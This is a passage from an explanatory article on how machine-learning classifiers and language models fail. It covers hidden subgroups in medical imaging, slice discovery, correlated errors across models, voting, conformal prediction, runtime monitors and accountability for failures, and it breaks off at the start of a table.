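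When Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia network on each institution separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It was apparently no worse at detecting pneumonia in Indiana than at the institutions where it was trained, and the pooled score had been too high.

An experiment supports this explanation. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets in which pneumonia was equally common at both institutions, and the resulting network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one institution, the score rose on the pooled test but not in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, and Zech and colleagues couldn't rule out other differences between the hospitals.

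The second case concerns a difference between images with the same label. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network that detects collapsed lungs, among other conditions. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain.

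A network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases treated with a drain, and 0.77 for cases without one. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found the problem. The network was worst at finding untreated cases, which can be fatal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a label covers distinct subgroups that nobody has recorded.

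### Auditing groups named in advance

The most direct way to look for groups on which a system performs badly is to list groups that might matter and measure the error rate for each. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this for commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They found that 79.6% of the people in one existing collection of test faces and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. In their own audit, they compared groups by gender and skin type together and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. If darker-skinned women made up 5% of a test set, an error rate of 34.7% for them would add only 1.7 percentage points to the overall error rate.

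Combining attributes was important because an audit that compared only women with men, or only darker with lighter skin, would have averaged the worst-served group with a better-served one.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the same approach with hip fractures. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance, and the researchers checked what share of each kind a network detected. The network detected 98.1% overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures, which are presumably the ones doctors most need help with.

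The number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. Ten attributes give 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 inputs would have about one input for each. With a much larger test set, a check with a 5% false alarm rate would still flag about 50 combinations even if the classifier were equally good on all of them.

Auditors also have to choose the right measure. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* compared models separately for men and women. GPT-5.4 had the best AUC but missed too many cases to work well as a detector on its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught most of the cases but raised many false alarms. An auditor who checked only AUC would have missed both problems.

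The main limitation is that auditors can only check what someone has recorded or thought of. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospital records seldom describe the technical properties of an image that can make a classifier fail. An audit by age and sex would therefore miss them.

### Letting software search for slices

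Automatic slice discovery searches for groups that nobody has named. The simplest version clusters images by the network's internal representation and looks for clusters with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the collapsed-lung images. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error one, a difference that a radiologist would probably notice. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, however, the same method failed to separate subgroups that the researchers already knew about.

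Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a more elaborate method with three steps.

1. *Embed.* A separate network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The builders of this network trained it on pictures with captions, so that a picture and a phrase that describes it get similar embeddings.
2. *Slice.* A statistical model divides the images into groups. Images in a group should have similar embeddings, and they should also tend to share a true label and a prediction. A setting controls how much weight the labels and predictions get. More weight gives groups with the same kind of error, while less weight gives groups that look more alike.
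3. *Describe.* Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase, out of thousands, that best matches what is left. If a bird detector keeps reporting birds in empty skies, for example, the phrase should have something to do with sky.

To measure how well Domino finds slices, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases with known slices from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some they made a subgroup rare in the training data, in others they linked the label to an irrelevant feature, and in the rest they gave one subgroup more wrong labels. They counted a slice as found if a large enough share of the inputs Domino grouped together belonged to it.

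Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice, and the name was among its top ten phrases about half the time.

These figures don't show how often Domino would find a natural slice, because the planted slices were all groups that people had already thought to label, and natural ones may be harder to describe. Domino could also succeed without finding every input in a slice. On photographs, when the classifier relied on an irrelevant feature, a very simple method did better than Domino's statistical model. It grouped the images by their true label and the classifier's answer, so that, for instance, all the birds the classifier had missed were together.

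### Language models as searchers

According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), slices found by clustering embeddings often lack a clear common theme, so recent methods try to make slices easier to understand by first tagging each input with attributes and then grouping the inputs by tag. Either people or a language model that accepts images can do the tagging.

*GH-ESD* (2025) uses language models to find errors in systems that locate objects within an image, where a failure may involve only one object or its position relative to another. A language model suggests patterns of failure, a model that handles both images and text looks for each pattern in particular regions, and a statistical check tests whether errors are more common there. *FailureAtlas* searches for errors in programs that generate pictures from text. Testers can write any prompt, so they don't need a data set that already contains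 the right case, but generating each picture is slow.

These methods can propose far more hypotheses than a human auditor, but they are limited to properties that a language model would suggest and the tagging model can detect. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* raises a related problem with embeddings. Developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took an image, so the embedding may contain little information about the property that caused the error.

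Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that a description from a separate language model isn't based on the reasoning of the classifier under study, so it may name the wrong cause. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use only those concepts to choose a label. To see how much a concept matters, the method sets it to absent and then to present, and measures how far the predicted label probabilities shift each time. If *c* is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and D₀ and D₁ are the two shifts, the score is

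T = (1 − c) D₀ + c D₁

The method picks the concepts with the highest average scores on misclassified images, groups those images by their predictions for these concepts, and reports the concepts that best characterise each group.

The formula gives a low score to a concept that the network is almost certain is present, even if the network is wrong about it and this caused the error. Setting such a concept to present changes almost nothing, so D₁ is close to zero, and D₀ gets very little weight. Konforti and colleagues still found that selecting concepts by this score improved the results considerably. Across several benchmarks, their method recovered well-known biases better than earlier methods did. However, it applies only to networks with this special design and can't identify a cause that is missing from the list of concepts.

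Benchmarks of this kind measure how well a method rediscovers errors that researchers planted or already knew about. *GH-ESD* criticises common benchmarks for relying on artificial links between label and background, which are simpler than failures in real use. Methods have improved since *Domino*, but it is therefore hard to estimate how likely they are to find an error that nobody suspects.

### Reading every mistake

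When a classifier makes few enough mistakes, experts can look at all of them. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one model made on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Five reviewers voted on the answers that no earlier panel had judged and discussed every disagreement. For one photograph of a yellow car with no taxi sign, the model had answered "taxi". The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and decided that the model was right.

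The reviewers found that 298 of the 676 answers were correct, were unclear, or had a faulty original label. The other 378 were real mistakes. In 78% of these, the model had confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. Another 14% looked like shortcuts. For example, the model identified a dishwasher in a picture that didn't contain one, and eight of the ten most similar training images showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view.

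The reviewers also looked for pairs of categories that the model often confused, and found no consistent pattern. Most pairs came up only once or twice, and the most frequent came up five times. Engineers therefore couldn't remove many of these mistakes by collecting more pictures of a few categories. However, the researchers collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models made an obvious mistake. A newer model not used in the selection got 42 of them right.

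This kind of review can find errors that nobody predicted, and it also corrects the dataset's labels. But the work doesn't fully carry over to the next model. A slightly more accurate model gave 198 answers that nobody had reviewed, and 92 of those turned out to be correct or to have a faulty label. The reviewers also never saw images where the model agreed with a wrong label. They could review only labelled photographs, and the inputs a classifier receives in use are seldom labelled.

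### Do explanations reveal unknown errors?

Another approach is to look for the cause inside the network instead of for patterns in its mistakes. In a well-known demonstration from 2016, an explanation method showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But people who saw the explanation could easily tell that snow was the wrong reason. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help people who don't know what they are looking for.

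The researchers planted shortcuts in the training images. For a network that estimates age from hand X-rays, for example, they put a hospital's tag on every image of a child before puberty. They trained other networks on images with stripes or a blurred background. They then added the planted feature to images without it, and counted a network as faulty only if this changed its answer to the category linked to that feature more than 85% of the time.

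Researchers tested three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps highlight the parts of an image that most affect the model's answer. Concept scores measure how much the answer depends on a concept the user supplies. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

Heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they also tended to highlight it for sound networks that didn't rely on it, so they could raise a false alarm. On images without the tag, heatmaps from the faulty networks gave no clear sign of a problem. Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes only if the user thought to test for them, and they detected the blur poorly even then.

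Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers told only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
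|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who both knew about possible shortcuts and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. Among the others, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the median answer for the faulty model from 4 to 3, but a 3 is neutral and wouldn't stop a hospital from installing the model.

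*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts effectively. It also compares explanations from networks with and without a planted shortcut. An engineer who suspects a network usually has no copy without the shortcut to compare it with. A person may also not notice a difference that a computer can measure.

A complete account of how a network works would in principle reveal any shortcut it uses. Two teams that study language models no longer make such an account their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully understanding a model's mechanisms had been the team's main long-term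 aim, but that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is the growing need to investigate why models misbehaved in known incidents. Investigators of such incidents already know that something went wrong, whereas the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had to work out whether anything had.

### What a search leaves unknown

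Finding some slices doesn't show how many are left. If Domino found four real slices, dividing by its 36% success rate wouldn't give a reliable total, because that rate applies to planted slices, and the slices a method misses probably differ in kind from the ones it finds. Two teams that search separately and find the same slices may both have found the easy ones, so their agreement doesn't show that the list is complete. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs could give its users "a false sense of security", and urge them to keep testing on accurately labelled, representative data as well.

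If a representative test shows that a classifier's failure rate in use is below 1%, then any slice on which it fails at least half the time can make up at most 2% of inputs. Undiscovered slices of this kind therefore have a limited effect on the overall failure rate, but the classifier could still fail for everyone in them. A random test of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of missing a slice that makes up 0.1% of inputs, yet a hospital that takes 100,000 scans a year would see about 100 scans from that slice.

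## What makes a system more reliable, and at what cost?

When engineers know which inputs a system gets wrong, they can collect more training examples like them or send such inputs to a person. To reduce errors that nobody has located yet, they can have several models vote, run one model several times, send uncertain cases to a person, monitor the network for signs of trouble, or change how they train it. Each measure removes errors with some causes but not others, and each takes money or staff time, or lowers accuracy.

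### How much a vote helps

Suppose three classifiers each get 5% of inputs wrong, and the system gives whatever answer at least two of them choose. If there are only two possible labels and the errors are independent, the vote fails when exactly two classifiers are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Now suppose that half of each classifier's errors have a cause common to all three, such as a type of scan that was missing from their training data. All three then fail together on 2.5% of inputs. On the rest, each fails independently about 2.6% of the time, which adds about 0.2 percentage points to the vote's error rate. The total is 2.7%, nearly four times as high as with independent errors. Adding more classifiers would barely reduce it. With nine, fully independent errors would give an error rate of about 0.003%, but the common cause would keep it at 2.5%.

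Engineers once hoped to get independent errors in ordinary software through N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification and the system takes a vote on their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the errors were independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

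Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some students made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Versions from both universities shared faults, so how either university taught its students is unlikely to be the main explanation.

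Voting among three versions would still have cut failures about 19-fold. Based on the published counts, the average version failed on about 702 of the million tests, while at least two of three randomly chosen versions would have failed together on about 37. If the versions had failed independently, that number would have been about one. Any of the six versions that never failed would have done better alone, but nobody could have identified them beforehand.

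The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it so strongly that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method was also expensive, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, so people are experimenting with the method again. If the same language model writes every version, however, its coding patterns may become a new common cause of failure.

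### Language models that fail together

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the published answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

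In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, and the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Their measure resembles error consistency, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the trend, because when the key is wrong, accurate models that all give the right answer will all be marked wrong.

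Shared errors also matter when one model grades another, because the judge may accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

A panel of judges solves this only if their errors differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of N judges is worth about

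N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. With nine judges and r = 0.39, that is 2.2, and no number of similar judges could raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. Even when all nine judges agreed on the first set, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the errors are debatable.

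Voting is also limited by the questions that every model gets wrong, since no method that picks one of their answers can get those right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one pool failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models based on the correlations between pairs of language models had predicted about 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, some of which may have faulty answer keys. But it suggests that a buyer who looks only at how similar pairs of models are will underestimate how often the whole pool fails.

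Even when at least one model answers a question correctly, the system still has to identify which one. In another of Chen's tests, the best of 15 models was right on 92.3% of questions, and choosing a correct model whenever there was one would have raised this to 96.7%. Programs trained to choose a model for each question achieved almost none of that gain. A language model given descriptions of the 15 models' strengths sent every question to the best overall model, so it did no better than that model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar gap. On 98.4% of its questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but the best single model was right on 90.5% and a majority vote on 84.3%.

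Choosing models that fail differently helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the difference was often small, such as 0.9 per 100 questions on one general test. On the hardest benchmark, the difference was 4.3 per 100, mainly because the diverse groups more often failed to reach a majority and left the question unanswered.

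These findings also bear on the earlier suggestion that employers could protect job applicants by using different models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain the whole 20%.

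### Asking one model many times

Running the same model repeatedly is simpler than combining several, and it removes a different kind of error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated the two kinds by having models make rough numerical estimates. One model's repeated estimates scattered independently around a fixed error, so averaging them reduces the scatter but not the fixed error. The fixed errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.65, so averaging across models removed only part of these errors.

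Adding more runs to a majority vote makes the answer the model gives most often more likely to win, whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 73% of the time with nine runs and 85% with 25. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the vote is right 27% of the time with nine runs and 15% with 25.

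*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) shows that voting, which means taking the most common of several answers, can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its chance of a right answer on most questions. Two small models answered 198 very hard science questions 64 times each. For one model, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, because a few questions gained as much as 66 percentage points, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. For the other model, voting lowered that chance on 65.7% of the questions. Voting would do much less harm with stronger models on ordinary questions, since their most common answer is usually right.

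A vote can discard a right answer the model found. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) ran two models nine times on each of 500 maths problems. On 6.6% of the problems, each model produced the right answer at least once but a wrong one outvoted it. The right answers to those problems can be recovered only if someone can check the models' answers.

The main drawback is the extra computing, since 25 runs take 25 times as much as one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, conclude that the winning answer is usually settled within a few dozen runs, so further runs are wasted. Strong agreement also doesn't prove that the winning answer is right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that switching on a model's reasoning mode made its wrong answers coincide more often in all ten comparisons.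 None of 280 tests of schemes that give more weight to confident answers showed a reliable improvement over a plain majority vote.

### Handing over uncertain cases

A system can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 inputs. The hospital that uses it refers the 100 inputs with the lowest confidence to a doctor, and these include 35 of the errors. The classifier then makes 15 errors on the remaining 900 inputs, so its error rate falls from 5% to 1.7%. A random 100 inputs would have included about five errors, leaving the rate at about 5%.

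The doctor has to review every referred case, and spends most of that time on the 65 that the classifier had right. If the doctor gets 10% of the referred cases wrong, the hospital makes 25 errors in total, which is half as many as before but more than the 15 expected from the classifier's figures alone.

A threshold such as "refer everything below 90% confidence" makes sense only if the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common way to calibrate a classifier is to adjust its temperature, the setting that also controls randomness in language models. For example, if answers given with 73% confidence are right only 62% of the time, engineers raise the temperature until the stated confidence falls to about 62%. They choose the temperature that fits best on labelled data held out from training. This corrects overconfidence, but the classifier still makes the same errors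 because the label with the highest score does not change.

Engineers can also set a statistical limit on the error rate at a given threshold. In the hospital example, 15 errors in 900 let them say with 95% confidence that the error rate on accepted inputs is below about 2.6%. This holds only if they fixed the threshold before looking at those inputs. If they try many thresholds and keep the best, they need a stricter calculation. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) tested a method of this kind on skin and tissue images. Referring more cases raised the guaranteed accuracy at first, but beyond some point the guarantee weakened because too few accepted cases remained to estimate it.

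### Giving several labels instead of one

Conformal prediction guarantees something else. Instead of one label, the system gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the steps, here with 500 labelled images that the classifier has never seen:

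1. For each image, subtract the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label from 1. A high result means that the classifier was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 500 results from lowest to highest and take the 451st, since 90% of 501 rounds up to 451. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For each new image, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 0.15.

If the classifier gives a new photograph probabilities of 55% for "Samoyed", 30% for "Pomeranian" and 5% for "white wolf", the set contains the first two. The method works because a new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. This is true however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier will give sets too long to be useful.

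The 90% target is an average over all images. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a skin classifier whose sets contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients but only 62% of black patients. If black patients are 5% of the total, the average still meets the target. In their experiment, the sets contained the right diagnosis too rarely for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and more often than necessary for harmless moles. Engineers can calibrate each group separately, but this requires enough labelled images of every group.

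The guarantee is also not very informative when there are only two labels. A tumour detector could meet a 90% target by answering "benign or malignant" for 90% of patients and giving a single wrong label to the other 10%. Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee that sets with one label are more accurate than the rest, though they usually are. A hospital that wants to act only on the most certain answers should use a confidence threshold that has its own guarantee.

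Neither kind of guarantee holds under distribution shift, because the calibration images no longer represent the images in use. When Mehrtens and colleagues tested tissue images from other clinics, the prediction sets missed the right label more often than guaranteed. The same happened when they changed only how common tumours were. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, so every new site may need its own labelled sample.

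In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the share of standard prediction sets that contained the right label fell from 87% to 50% as researchers added more noise to photographs. Methods that allow for a certain amount of shift did better, but they also got worse as the noise increased.

### Monitors inside the network

A confidence threshold uses only the network's final output. A runtime monitor also looks at the network's structure or inner layers and raises an alarm when an answer seems wrong. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024) tried to reproduce and compare three of them:

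- *SelfChecker* estimates which label each layer's activity most resembles, based on the training data. It raises an alarm if most of the layers it has selected disagree with the final answer.
- *DeepInfer* works backwards from a correct output to calculate what the input should look like, and then checks each new input against those conditions.
- *Prophecy* learns rules that link the activity of individual neurons to right and wrong answers.

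SelfChecker gave the clearest result, catching 1,244 (64%) of the 1,955 mistakes a network made on 10,000 small photographs. It also raised false alarms on 207 of the 8,045 correct answers. If a person handled every alarm, the network's error rate on the remaining images would be 8.3%, compared with 19.6% on the full set. But SelfChecker first needed 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes of memory for analysis, then another 23 minutes to check the photographs. The other two monitors checked them in under 30 seconds.

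Prophecy caught only 5% of the mistakes on the same photographs. It did much better after the researchers trained it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but it then wrongly flagged 18% of the correct answers as mistakes. DeepInfer couldn't process images until the researchers modified it, and they could only partly reproduce its published results. SelfChecker at first failed on tables of bank and medical data.

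The study ranks DeepInfer best overall, but this is hard to accept because its counts are inconsistent. The SelfChecker results include 1,955 mistakes by the image network, while the DeepInfer results imply 4,401 by the same network. The study also rejects simple confidence scores as unreliable, based on earlier work, but Mehrtens and colleagues cite later comparisons in which more elaborate uncertainty estimates did not consistently beat a single network's own confidence. A monitor is therefore worth comparing with a simple confidence threshold first. Like calibration, monitors that learn from training data may fail on inputs unlike that data.

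### Updates that introduce fewer errors

An update can raise accuracy while introducing errors on inputs that the old version got right. One remedy is distillation, in which the new network learns to match the old one's probabilities as well as the correct labels. Engineers choose how much weight to give each. More weight on the old network reduces churn, but it also teaches the new network the old one's mistakes, which can limit the gain in accuracy.

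Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, try to reduce only the harmful changes, which they call negative flips. A negative flip is an input that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. Their method makes the new network imitate the old one more strongly on training examples that the old one classified correctly, which leaves it freer to give different answers elsewhere. They also found that negative flips fell further when the new network imitated a combination of several networks.

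In the earlier example, 9% of the answers changed when accuracy rose from 95% to 96%. If the new version had instead corrected only two fifths of the old errors and made new ones on 1% of inputs, it would be just as accurate, but only 3% of the answers would have changed. Users would find this update much easier to adjust to, though more of the old errors would remain.

### Training against known weaknesses

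If engineers know that blur or poor lighting causes errors, they can add blurred or darkened copies of the training images with the same labels. This is called data augmentation. It usually improves accuracy on the kinds of alteration they chose, but it gives no guarantee and may not help with other kinds.

Adversarial training is stricter because it searches for the small changes most likely to fool the network and trains on those. It often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The network that Dong and colleagues trained on deliberately altered images, described in the section on failure rates, had about twice the test error of the ordinary one.

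Certified robustness goes further by proving, for a particular image, that no change to the pixels below a certain size can alter the label. One method classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, a small change to the original image can't alter it. The noise hides fine detail, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and the model has to run many times for each image. The proof covers only small changes to the pixels, not fog or a new scanner. It also doesn't show that the label is right, since the classifier from the first section that answers "dog" to everything would be certified on every image.

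### Matching the measure to the cause

Engineers can often identify the kind of error by rerunning the failed input, trying it on other models and checking the previous version's output for it.

| What the engineers find | Likely cause | What helps | What does little |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails on some runs but is usually right | Random variation | A vote over repeated runs | An update to the calibration |
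| The model fails on every run, but other models succeed | A fixed error of this model | More training examples, or a vote with different models | More runs of the same model |
| Most models give the same wrong answer | A shared error | A person or another independent check | A larger vote |
| Errors increase at a new site | Distribution shift | New labelled data for recalibration or retraining | The old thresholds and prediction sets |
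| The old version was right | A negative flip | Training that penalises new errors | A higher overall accuracy target |

Deterministic inference makes a model's arithmetic repeatable, but it solves none of these problems. If a model answers a question correctly on six runs out of ten, deterministic inference makes it give the same answer every time, and that answer may be wrong. Engineers can then reproduce the error and look for its cause, but they can no longer correct it by running the model several times and taking the most common answer.

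## Who answers for failures, and what evidence do they need?

Reproducing an error lets engineers look for its cause, but it doesn't settle who has to answer for it. Accountability is a duty to explain a failure and bear its consequences, and it means little unless somebody can enforce it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which one party owes explanations to a "forum" that can question it, judge it and possibly punish it. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a professional body or a journalist. Any accountability arrangement has to specify who is accountable, to whom, for what, and what they owe.

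Liability is the duty to compensate people for harm. It is narrower than responsibility in general, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse the two. A company may pay an injured customer without explaining what went wrong, or it may fully explain a failure for which it owes no compensation.

Consistent systems can make their developers more accountable for some failures, because a failure that can be reproduced on demand is hard to deny. In many cases, however, the obstacle to accountability is not a lack of technical evidence.

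### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it easier for harm to occur without anyone answering for it, and described four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, argue that machine learning has made all four harder to overcome.

Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a system that nobody can easily tell whose decision caused a harm. One team may choose the data, another may train the network, and a hospital's staff may monitor it in use. The training team often starts from a general-purpose network that another company trained. That company may share the blame for a bad use if it never specified what its network was suitable for. Cooper and colleagues consider such harms difficult but possible to trace, and suggest auditing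 each stage of development instead of only the finished system.

Rules can also assign responsibilities in advance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) discusses a voluntary code for companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under the code, each company has to decide who is responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This helps within a company, but it doesn't divide responsibility between the company and others that build on its model.

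Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable in software. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because even a good network makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94% accuracy. If it misclassifies about 60 of 1,000 patients, the developer can describe every one of those errors as expected. But the 6% error rate results from people's decisions about what data to collect and when the detector was good enough to release. The rate is also an average, and if the detector often gets a particular kind of lesion wrong, patients with that lesion can fairly ask why nobody checked for this.

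People can also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the harm but has no intentions. It is especially easy for a developer to blame chance for a missed tumour, because changing the order of the training examples can change which tumours a network misses. But people decided how to train the network and which trained version to release.

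Nissenbaum's last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies assert strong rights over their products, including trade secrets that keep auditors out, while their terms of service disclaim responsibility for harm. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses from its AI agent.

None of these barriers is inevitable. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists set out to reduce discrimination by algorithms when they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable property of statistics. Computer scientists could approach other failures the same way.

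### Judging everyone by the same rule

Consistency contributes most directly to accountability when a system makes decisions about people. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, call the property they want procedural regularity, which means that the same rule applies to everyone and that others can check this afterwards. It requires four guarantees:

- The same rule produced every decision.
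- The decision-maker fixed and recorded the rule before knowing whom it would affect.
- The rule and the recorded inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random choice.

Publishing the source code doesn't provide these guarantees. The code that trains a neural network shows the training procedure but not the resulting rule. A person who receives an unfavorable decision may also doubt that the official used the published rule. Some secrecy is also legitimate, since a tax authority that published its method for choosing whom to audit would help people evade tax.

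Kroll and colleagues suggest cryptographic tools that work even when the rule stays secret. Before making any decisions, the decision-maker can publish a commitment, which is a short code calculated from the rule. For a neural network, the rule would be the file of weights and the software around it. The code doesn't reveal the rule, but finding a different rule that matches the same code is practically impossible. An inspector who later receives the weights and software can therefore confirm that nobody has altered them. A zero-knowledge proof can also show outsiders that a decision followed from the committed rule without revealing the rule or anyone's private data.

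The guarantee about random choices prevents an abuse that ordinary records would not show. The refund agent in the first section denied two of five identical requests. An employee who wanted to turn down a particular customer could rerun it until it refused. If each run has a 40% chance of refusal, five runs would produce at least one refusal 92% of the time, and the record of the last run would look normal. To prevent this, the company could commit to a secret number in advance and combine it with a number drawn in public. The result would be the random seed for a single binding run, which an inspector could later repeat.

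A procedurally regular rule can still be a bad one, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. A hiring model that always rejects the same 10% of qualified applicants could satisfy all four guarantees. Those applicants would know that the employer had applied the same rule to everyone, but they would still have been wrongly rejected.

### What a replay requires

An investigator needs more than the model and the question to replay a decision, for the reasons given in the section on why outputs vary.

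| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
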